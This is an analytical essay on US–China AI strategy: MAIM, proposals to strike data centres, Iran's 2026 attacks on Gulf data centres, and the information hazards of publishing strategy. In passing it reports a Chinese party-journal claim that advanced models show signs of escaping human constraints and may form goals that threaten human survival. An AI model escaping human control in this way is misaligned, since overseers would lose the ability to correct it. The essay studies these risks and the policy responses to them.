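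The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had attracted attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. That month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In a report on a possible turning point for Chinese and American AI (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline. It quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the two Cold War powers had cooperated to prevent nuclear war and that no country wants AI to take over.

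CCTV also presented fear of an AI apocalypse as widespread among the American public. It quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that the United States would win the race in military AI. It described how American forces had nearly intercepted a ship because of a false AI-generated report, but called the target only a merchant ship, although American reports had said it was Chinese. CCTV's audience therefore heard a less confrontational account of reckless American AI use than Americans did.

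Suspicion of containment is just as easy to find. In August 2026 the news and commentary site Guancha.cn interviewed Cai for *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The site's introduction describes American alarm at Chinese models as "something close to panic" and traces a campaign to hem in Chinese technology back to the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei. Cai's academic article is more measured. In September, Zhou Li (2026) wrote in an essay on AI and world order, published by a Beijing reading club, that the United States treats AI as an important tool of national security.

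This suspicion was reasonable because Amodei's essays and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also supported the chip restrictions. A Chinese official could fully believe the warnings and still conclude that the proposed remedies would keep China behind.

There is less evidence that Chinese strategists read the AGI essays as threats. An article in China-US Focus describes the AI race as a new driver of military competition, in which each country spends more because it fears falling behind. A report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, reproduced on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, quoted a more alarming proposal from Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at an American think tank. He urged the US government to prepare for scenarios in which it might have to stop China from achieving AGI. The measures he had in mind included espionage and military strikes on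 Chinese data centres. It is unknown how strategists in Beijing reacted, but an official who had read the report would have had little reason to consider MAIM purely theoretical.

The most authoritative Chinese text is Qing Yuan (2026), an article on how to respond to the challenges of governing AI, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. The byline gives no institution. Qing Yuan accepted that AI might threaten human survival, but also complained of containment, accusing "individual countries", a common way of referring to the United States without naming it, of exaggerating the security aspects of AI, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In Qing Yuan's view, this behaviour had damaged trust so badly that the major powers could hardly cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. For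 Chinese leaders who share this view, agreeing with Americans about the danger will not be enough reason to accept American proposals for reducing it.

### Do Chinese leaders expect superintelligence?

MAIM also requires Beijing to expect AI so powerful that a rival's success would be intolerable. Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that Chinese elites were not thinking about AI in this way. In October 2025 the political economist Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, wanted the government to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, which is a contest for customers with no fixed end. Zhou wrote that AI is first of all a human-made tool, and discussed competition mainly in terms of cheap open models and electricity supplies. Kyle Chan of Brookings said it was hard to call the rivalry a race because the two countries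 have such different goals, according to the summary of *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a 2026 New York Times podcast.

Not everyone in China thought this way. After a visit in 2024, the American physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu described a "quiet confidence" among investors and technologists in Beijing that China would not fall far behind in a race for AGI or superintelligence. *Gwern on creating your own AI race* quotes his account. Hsu didn't name the people he met, and they may have told him what they wanted a foreign visitor to believe.

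The scepticism weakened in 2026. The Chinese government's 2017 term *tongyong rengong zhineng* could have meant either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new Five-Year Plan lists the term separately from general-purpose models, so the second meaning is now much more likely. A growing number of Chinese scientists also see self-improving AI as a promising path to AGI, but they generally don't expect the sudden, software-driven explosion that many people in Silicon Valley do.

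Chinese companies have also become more open about such plans. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

This difference matters for MAIM because a government that expects AGI to do the work of a skilled employee will want to build it, but has little reason to risk a war to stop someone else from building it. In the sabotage game, sabotage made sense only if the rival was at least 62.5% sure that the leader would otherwise succeed. An official who gives today's methods only a 50% chance of being able to produce superintelligence can't be that sure, however much spies report about American projects.

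Qing Yuan's essay is the best evidence that beliefs in Beijing may be changing further. It says the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

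The warning about survival is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. As jacquesthibs notes, its key term, *zhineng baofa*, can mean an intelligence explosion, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Other readers may regard the essay as the journal's opinion and not as a change of policy.

However, the sentence was probably deliberate. Eleven days later the journal's website published a shorter version (2026) that repeated it word for word. The editors cut the second half of the essay, including the complaints about export controls, but kept the mention of a threat to human survival.

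Qing Yuan recommended firm red lines, better monitoring and cooperation that begins with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, but did not propose slowing down. Three days after the essay appeared, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese government's short record of the meeting added little detail.

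Qing Yuan's essay shows that the party's editors are willing to publish the kind of fear Noah Smith wanted China to feel, though the danger it describes is AI that escapes everyone's control, including China's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat that danger as a reason for sabotage, whereas Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage it alone and that all should govern AI together. A frightened government might attack a rival's data centres, but it might also negotiate or make its own systems safer.

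### What silence about MAIM can show

The claim that China would resort to sabotage still comes mainly from Americans. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, predicts that Xi would not "stand idly by" if the United States were about to gain a monopoly on power. Delaney's estimate is also an outsider's judgement. No public Chinese statement confirms or contradicts either.

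Chinese officials would have good reasons to keep quiet about MAIM even if they had studied it closely. Announcing a plan to sabotage American data centres would invite retaliation and contradict China's public calls for cooperation, while ruling out sabotage would give up a possible advantage. Editors would also have trouble with MAIM, because almost nothing would remain of it if they cut the race with the United States, whereas *AI 2027* would still be a story about AI. Some Chinese discussion may also exist in military or academic journals that foreigners cannot easily read.

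Public silence is weak evidence about what Chinese planners know. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have studied MAIM seriously, and that the chance of nothing about it becoming public is 80% if they have and 95% if they have not. Public silence should then lower the estimate only to about 46%.

The silence is much stronger evidence that MAIM has not become common knowledge. The second edition of Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy* answered Western commentators, but American officials have no Chinese response to *Superintelligence Strategy* to study. They might believe that Chinese officials understand the idea, but they cannot tell whether those officials would see an attack on a data centre as limited sabotage or as the start of a war. Even a hostile Chinese review would be more useful than silence, because it would show which parts of the argument its author had understood and which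 China was likely to reject.

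## Do public calls to attack data centers make attacks more acceptable?

How the US or Chinese government would interpret an attack on a data centre depends partly on norms, the shared standards by which states judge each other's conduct. Since 2023, several American authors have argued publicly that states should attack data centres in some circumstances, or that they will. If governments came to accept such attacks, the threat of sabotage would be more credible. Governments might also become more willing to attack data centres for reasons these authors did not have in mind.

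### Who has called for what?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in TIME magazine that six months was not nearly enough. He expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so he wanted governments to impose an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

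Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted the major powers to warn any country building an unmonitored data centre and, if the warning failed, to destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike.

That November, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and monitor any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article XII would allow members to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Members would need credible evidence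 that someone was trying to build superintelligence and, except in emergencies, would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The attacker would also have to publish a list of its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Countries that had never joined, or had withdrawn, could be attacked on the same terms.

Yudkowsky has conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such threats would probably be unnecessary, because once political leaders understood how dangerous a race was for all of them, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them to a treaty.

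Enforcing a treaty differs from preventive action by one state, which decides for itself that a rival's project is too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are concerned with preventive action. They expect states to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and they want to make the sabotage more orderly. But the draft treaty also allows some unilateral action. A single member can attack first, and the treaty's executive council reviews the attack afterwards. The council would initially consist of the United States and China. If it needed consensus to condemn an attack, as it does to amend the treaty, either country could block condemnation of its own attacks.

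Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that lawful force is meant to be predictable, so that people can avoid it by obeying the law, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a lone attacker's violence. He adds that such violence would not work, because a ban has to hold everywhere and destroying one data centre with a truck bomb would leave all the others running. One commenter objected that states can be capricious too, and that people outside government sometimes use force to uphold the rules, as Parliament did against Charles I. That is a fair objection to the moral distinction, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's argument that individual attacks would not work. Neither the draft treaty nor Hendrycks and Khoja's essay proposes that anyone except states use force.

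### Does stating the threat plainly help?

Yudkowsky had two reasons for mentioning airstrikes. He wanted readers to understand that governments would actually enforce the treaty, and he thought wars often start because a country doesn't foresee what will provoke them. He mentions a theory that Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939, and a similar theory about Saddam Hussein and Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, Yudkowsky would want the great powers to tell it plainly that they would destroy the building with conventional weapons. Scher and colleagues likewise made their enforcement article explicit because they thought clarity would strengthen deterrence and let them include safeguards against misuse.

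On this reasoning, making attacks more acceptable could lead to fewer of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten countries want to build a forbidden data centre. If they see only a 20% chance that the coalition will attack, eight go ahead, and the expected number of attacks is 1.6. If wider acceptance raises the chance to 80% and only one country goes ahead, the expected number falls to 0.8. But if it also leads to two attacks on ordinary data centres in unrelated wars, the total rises to 2.8. The result depends on whether people who accept the attacks also remember the conditions attached to them.

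Some people lost track of the conditions almost at once. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. He had not proposed this, and he later wrote that a conventional missile would be enough and that he considers the taboo on using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the postwar era. But he had asked governments to risk a nuclear exchange, which made the mistake easier to make. He also complains that opponents say he called for bombing data centres and leave out the treaty.

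Within days of the TIME article's publication, a reporter in the White House press room asked about its prediction that everyone would die, and some people there laughed. The reporter did not mention airstrikes, so the exchange is not evidence that anyone in government had started to find them acceptable.

### How norms change

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the spread of a norm in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard. If enough governments agree, others quickly join in a "norm cascade", largely because they care about their reputation. Finally, officials and lawyers take the norm for granted. The cascade seldom starts before about a third of states have accepted the norm, and some states matter more than others. For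 example, about 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed one that December.

By this standard, the idea that states may attack dangerous AI projects is still in the first stage. Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and their co-authors are norm entrepreneurs backed by organizations, but no government appears to have publicly endorsed the draft treaty or MAIM.

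Norm entrepreneurs often try to link a new norm to one already accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja do this when they call sabotage self-defence and write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. The MIRI draft appeals to Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and governments disagree about how imminent an attack must be before they may act against it.

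Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but write that geopolitical norms "adapt to strategic realities". Their example is MAD, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They expect security experts to become more wary of anyone building superintelligence, and more tolerant of efforts to stop it, as the experts come to understand what it could do. Governments would then have little trouble justifying sabotage at home or abroad.

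In that account, norms change because the facts change, without anyone having to campaign for it. But the experts have to learn about the danger from someone, and Hendrycks and Khoja are among those trying to teach them. An official who read their essay and began to think of a cyberattack on a data centre as self-defence would be adapting to the essay as well as to strategic realities. Readers who worry about this may accept what Hendrycks and Khoja say about the danger and doubt only that the new norm would have developed without such essays.

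Norms also do not always follow what strategy seems to favour. Nuclear weapons became far more numerous and accurate after 1945, yet by Tannenwald's account the taboo against using them grew stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that facts set limits, because no author could have persuaded governments to accept mutual destruction before the weapons existed. But the same facts about AI could support a norm of sabotaging dangerous projects, one of leaving data centres alone or one of inspecting them, and public argument can influence which norm governments choose.

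A direct test would resemble the survey experiments on nuclear weapons. Researchers could show every participant a news story about a rival country's AI project, and also show some of them the case for MAIM or for an enforced treaty. If the participants who read the argument approved of an airstrike more often than the others, the argument would have increased support for an attack. Another version could omit the treaty from the story to test whether people who had read Yudkowsky's argument still insisted on one. Public approval matters because it affects what officials think they can justify.

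### Nuclear sites as a precedent

Attacks on nuclear sites show that governments can become more tolerant of preventive force without any treaty. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States and the rest of the Security Council condemned the attack. When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments protested. In June 2025 Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States bombed Iran too, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow. Washington told the United Nations it had acted in collective self-defence. China and Russia condemned the American attack, so not all governments have changed their position as Washington has.

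Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions, along with Stuxnet and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998. However, neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and international obligations restricted both countries' weapons programmes. No comparable agreement restricts American or Chinese data centres. A government could consider the strikes on Iran justified and still regard an attack on a Chinese data centre as reckless.

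### Data centres in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that a drone that landed nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the strikes the first documented time that anyone deliberately targeted commercial data centres in a military operation.

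Iran gave a military reason for attacking the data centers. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said the facilities supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an Iranian news agency saying that Iran targeted the Bahrain site to identify what role such centers played in those activities. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, which it reportedly used during the war to assess intelligence and identify targets. Iran may therefore have wanted to disrupt AI that its enemies were already using, rather than to stop a rival before it builds superintelligence.

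*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests three plausible reasons for Iran's strikes on data centers. The strikes could scare investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology companies, they might damage military capabilities or reveal something about them, and they disrupted ordinary people's lives. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings it hit.

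Iranian state media made further threats on 31 March, naming Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Two days later the Revolutionary Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. In a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), they described this as a response to the killing of Iranians.

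The threat closest to the subject of the AGI essays was against Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In a video, the Guards promised its "complete and utter annihilation", but The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that they would strike only if the United States carried out its threats to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure. They chose an AI project as a target for retaliation and did not say they feared what it might create.

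None of these stated reasons concerns Yudkowsky, MAIM or superintelligence. Iran may have had influences it didn't name, but it had enough reason to attack American companies in the Gulf without having read any of these essays. The evidence in this case suggests that the essays didn't influence its decision.

Actual attacks may do more than any essay to make data centres seem like normal targets. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects physical attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East. Iran may not be the only attacker, since NDTV mentions reports that American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran in March.

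The war also supports MAIM's claim that data centres are easy to disrupt. Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker can shut one down by disabling some of its cooling equipment, and Amazon's sites in the Emirates were still not working normally eleven days after the attack. But Iran was already at war, so its attacks are weak evidence of how the United States would respond if someone destroyed an AI data centre in peacetime.

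### Legal and diplomatic protection

In wartime, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that this depends on what the particular building is doing at that moment. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that any military was using the buildings Iran hit. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises. A military must decide that a building is a lawful target before attacking it, so it cannot attack to find out whether it is one. The prevailing view is that a military in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

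These rules would seldom permit the kind of attack MAIM involves. A data centre that trains or runs military AI during a war is a lawful target, but according to Just Security, having trained a military model in the past does not alone make it one. If a company were training a general model that might someday give its government a decisive advantage, an attacker would have to show that the model's military contribution was more than speculative. In peacetime, the attacker would first need a legal justification for using force at all.

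Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel consider the whole building a military objective, and do not count harm to its civilian servers when judging whether an attack is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count that harm. The American view therefore gives American data centres less protection than the Red Cross's would.

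Cyberattacks are also subject to a voluntary norm. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that a state should not breach its obligations under international law by using cyber operations to intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The UN General Assembly endorsed their report that December. Governments can evidently endorse a norm without keeping to it, since hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine the same month, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

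Each government decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. RUSI notes that regulations in the European Union, Britain and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential. If Washington applied that label to the data centres where companies train their most advanced models, and China sabotaged one, Washington could accuse China of breaking the norm. China could answer that it had acted lawfully in self-defence, and the norm's wording would not settle the dispute.

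Groups that want stronger protection for data centres are norm entrepreneurs too, and they can cite the damage in the Gulf as a concrete harm. The Lebanese digital rights organization SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and that governments and companies must take precautions to keep them from qualifying. UNIDIR asks whether those precautions might include physically separating military from civilian computing. It suggests a new UN forum on cybersecurity for discussing how to protect buildings that serve both.

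India and Pakistan offer a model for a more specific agreement. In December 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of where these are every January since 1992, even after they fought in Kargil in 1999. The United States and China could exchange similar lists of AI data centres, as a step towards the promise Mazarr recommends. MIRI's draft treaty suggests how such protection could coexist with enforcement, since it lets countries keep using monitored chips for permitted work and reserves force for forbidden projects. But India and Pakistan protected each other's installations without agreeing on what went on inside them, whereas an agreement that protected only ordinary data centres would require the United States and China to agree on which projects were dangerous.

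## When does publishing a strategy do more harm than good?

A published strategy can do harm even if it changes no norms. It might alarm an adversary, give it useful information, or seem to reveal a government's plans. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangers of this kind and defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are.

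### How true information can hurt

Bostrom used the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. Once physicists knew that fission could power a bomb, those with enough resources could work out how to build one. The idea of sabotaging a rival's AI project instead of trying to overtake it could be an idea hazard too. If Hendrycks was right that China had not been considering such sabotage, an article about MAIM might have given Chinese officials the idea.

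Drawing attention to an idea can be harmful even when everyone already knows it, a risk called an attention hazard. Bostrom warned that a country that openly debates its worst weaknesses helps an adversary choose among countless ways of doing harm. Any military planner knows that data centres are large buildings full of expensive chips. But if prominent Americans repeatedly describe them as the weak point of American power, a hostile planner has more reason to study them first.

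A template hazard comes from giving others a pattern to copy. Any Chinese official who read the Commission's call for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project could also see how China might organize one. A signalling hazard comes from what a text reveals about its author. Schmidt and Wang had both worked closely with the Pentagon, so a Chinese reader might take their interest in sabotage as a sign that Washington was preparing it. If Washington was not preparing it, the harm would come from a false conclusion and so fall outside Bostrom's definition.

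Bostrom also described hazards that work through expectations. In a norm hazard, true information disrupts a norm that people keep only because they expect others to keep it. An accurate report that two companies have started cutting corners on safety could persuade the rest to do the same. In a recognition hazard, saying publicly what everyone already knows stops people from ignoring it. The United States and China might each know that the other has hackers inside its AI companies, and tolerate this as long as nobody mentions it. A well-documented essay could force both governments to respond by making the hacking common knowledge, which in other cases can help governments restrain themselves.

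True information can also weaken a threat. Bostrom pointed out that a threat to let a crisis get out of control works only while nobody is sure how leaders would behave in one. If an American analyst proved that a president would back down after an attack on a data centre, China would have less reason to hold back.

Theoretical statement "war is coming" may be false when an author writes it and true a year later because people believed it. Bostrom left out this danger, the one most specific to self-fulfilling texts. He set aside false information and statements that are themselves harmful acts, such as a dictator's order to invade. An author who checks a draft only for dangerous facts could miss the danger of a false prediction that comes true.

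### The most optimistic author decides

Even authors who all want the best for everyone can publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained this problem, which they named the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can release something, it comes out as soon as one of them thinks it would do good. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic person, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

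Suppose that publishing a text would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each author who could publish it estimates this value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single author would publish about 16% of the time. If *N* authors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, which is about 50% for four authors and 82% for ten. This happens even though no author in the model is selfish or biased, because one favourable estimate is enough for the text to be published, however many other authors judge it harmful.

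In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which a few governments had kept secret. Its staff had pieced the account together. They believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the risk that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. The magazine was able to publish even though everyone else who knew the secret had kept it. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the decision was a mistake.

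One remedy is for each author to ask how good the text would be if everyone else who could publish it had decided not to. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial texts are equally common, four authors do best if each publishes only when their estimate of the text's value is above 1, instead of above zero. The chance that the harmful text appears then falls from 50% to about 9%, while a text with a true value of +1 would still appear 94% of the time.

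Authors can also consult one another, or leave the decision to a vote or an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until the following February, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

The model fits strategy writing that gives away an idea, since one article can do that. It fits less well when the aim is to change what two governments expect of each other, which takes a text that many people read and believe. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a text's power to change its subject depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how much it matters to them. An unknown blogger could therefore release an idea that more prominent authors had withheld, but probably could not create a focal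 point. AI strategists also read the same sources and each other's work, so their errors are not independent, and a vote among them will not catch a mistake they all share.

A stronger objection is that mavericks have often been right. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought Daniel Ellsberg should not leak them, but he did, and they revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others, and that a fair vote might have to include the people the secret affected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends acting alone more generally and notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

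### The case for openness

Somebody has to describe a threat before it can deter anyone. Governments are often reluctant to discuss sabotage, so an outside author may be the only person willing to do it in public.

Officials may already have thought of the strategy an author is worried about giving them. Mowshowitz presumed that the American government was already preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres in secret, though he said he had no knowledge of any. This is plausible, because military staffs routinely plan attacks on a rival's most valuable facilities. If officials already know everything in a text, they will learn nothing harmful or useful from it, but publishing it could still assure each government that the other knows. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when both governments understand a danger but neither is sure that the other does, and when discussing it publicly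 would not embarrass either into retaliating.

Publication also exposes a strategy to critics. Abecassis, Arnold and Mazarr could point out weaknesses in MAIM because it was public. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had only briefed the White House, the plan would have met fewer objections, and probably none from people who wanted a different policy altogether.

Criticism may come late, though. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies tend to shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Van Basshuysen describes how governments used this finding to justify spending cuts before 2013, when Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and his colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the analysis. By then, several other economists had reported similar results.

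Van Basshuysen thinks the real problem is texts with more influence than their evidence justifies, and suggests more competition between texts. Competition helps people find the truth, but it makes coordination harder, just as drivers would find it harder to coordinate if a second bystander started directing traffic.

Attempts at secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He adds that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that rules restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders favour secrecy partly because their power comes from access to secrets.

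### Weighing the risks

Suppose an author expects that publishing a text would reduce the chance of war by 2 percentage points but increase the chance of a sabotage crisis by 5 points. Suppose also that a war would be ten times as bad as a crisis. Publishing would then prevent more expected harm (0.02 × 10 = 0.20) than it would cause (0.05 × 1 = 0.05), so the text is worth publishing. If it reduced the chance of war by less than half a point, it would cause more expected harm than it prevented, and the author should keep it private.

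The answer therefore depends on whether the reduction is nearer to two points or to zero, which is very hard to estimate. The interviews with former Soviet officials give some reason to expect a small reduction, but they also suggest that a text may not cause many crises.

The calculation also treats crises and wars as separate. Suppose the 2-point reduction doesn't count wars that begin as sabotage crises, and that a fraction *r* of the extra crises become wars. The expected harm is then 0.05 × (1 + 10*r*), which reaches 0.20 when *r* is 0.3. If more than 30% of the extra crises led to war, publication would do more harm than good.

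The unilateralist's curse can also change the answer. Suppose four authors with similar drafts estimate the reduction at 2 points, 0.4 points, zero and −0.8 points (the last expects the text to make war more likely). Only the first would publish. But their average estimate is 0.4 points, below the half point needed to justify publication. Unless the first author knows something the others don't, all four should keep their drafts private.

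Publishing a text with part of it cut is often better than publishing all of it or none of it. If removing a discussion of which facilities are easiest to attack halved the extra risk of a crisis, the harm would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. Even if the cut made the argument less convincing and lowered the benefit from 0.20 to 0.19, the net gain would rise from 0.15 to 0.165.

### Writing in order to be believed

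An author who wants a prediction to come true has a reason to state it more confidently than the evidence supports, which is a problem even if the text does no other harm.

Philosophers of science have debated the same problem since the COVID-19 pandemic, when forecasts of infections frightened people into staying home, which made the forecasts less accurate. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued that changing people's behaviour "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) identifies four complaints behind this view. A scientist who uses a model in this way hides what they are really doing, takes over a job that belongs to politicians, misrepresents the subject and may impose an outcome other people do not want.

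All four complaints could apply to a strategist who tries to create deterrence by reporting that it already exists. But readers don't expect every author to be neutral. As Ortmann notes, a politician who announces "we will win the war" is obviously trying to raise morale, and some people think central bankers may use forecasts to steer inflation. Think-tank reports are harder to judge because they often look like research but exist to influence policy.

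In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), van Basshuysen argues that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose of a model. In 2021, however, he and his colleagues had ruled out "wishful modelling", which is choosing a model for the effect one hopes it will have. They thought a model's good effects could be counted only afterwards. Ortmann doubts that this rule is workable, because a scientist who expects a forecast to change behaviour can hardly pretend not to.

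Ortmann thinks it is possible to influence people in this way without deceiving them. A doctor who tells a patient "you will live longer if you live more healthily" hopes to change the patient's behaviour, but is also telling the truth. A strategist could likewise write "neither government will race if both expect sabotage" instead of "neither government will race". But Ortmann considers it deceitful to present a self-fulfilling prophecy as inevitable.

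A forecast can account for its own influence. Van Basshuysen cites the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the chance that a leading state holds back is 20% plus half of whatever chance a trusted author publishes. If the author publishes 40%, the real chance is also 40% (20% + 20%), so the forecast is accurate. If the author publishes 90%, the real chance rises to 65%, so the exaggeration produces more restraint but overstates the chance by 25 percentage points.

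Exaggeration works only while readers trust the author. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. An honest author would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so a reader who knows the author is honest should become 90% confident in it. An author who only hoped the claim was true would make it 90% of the time either way. If the reader thinks the author is equally likely to be honest or hopeful, the claim should raise the reader's confidence only to about 64%. Honest strategists therefore lose influence when others state their hopes as facts. Governments have particular reason to distrust foreign authors.

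Authors who write to be believed also have an excuse when they are wrong. If a government raced for superintelligence despite the threat of sabotage, a supporter of MAIM could say that the government's leaders had not yet understood their situation. That might be true, but if supporters can always say it, nothing could count against the prediction. People who publish warnings have the opposite excuse, because they can claim credit for any disaster that does not happen. Ortmann points out that anyone could defend a bad pandemic model by saying that it would have been right if people had not reacted to it.

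### What authors could do

Authors could begin by labelling the claims whose truth depends on people believing them. This would go further than Delaney's split between descriptive and normative MAIM. The labels might make a text less stirring, but readers could check the factual claims even if they distrusted the author's hopes.

Authors could also say in advance what would prove them wrong. Someone who predicts that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race could set a date for judging the prediction and specify what would show that a government was racing and that its leaders knew about the threat. If the leaders knew and raced anyway, the author could no longer claim that they hadn't heard about it.

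Private review before publication could catch dangerous details and misleading signals. Reviewers should include people who disagree with the author and, for a text about China, someone who knows how Chinese officials are likely to read it. Privacy can make reviewers more candid. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee seemed to voice less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. But reviewers from one social circle may share the author's mistakes, and a reviewer with a veto could use it to suppress criticism.

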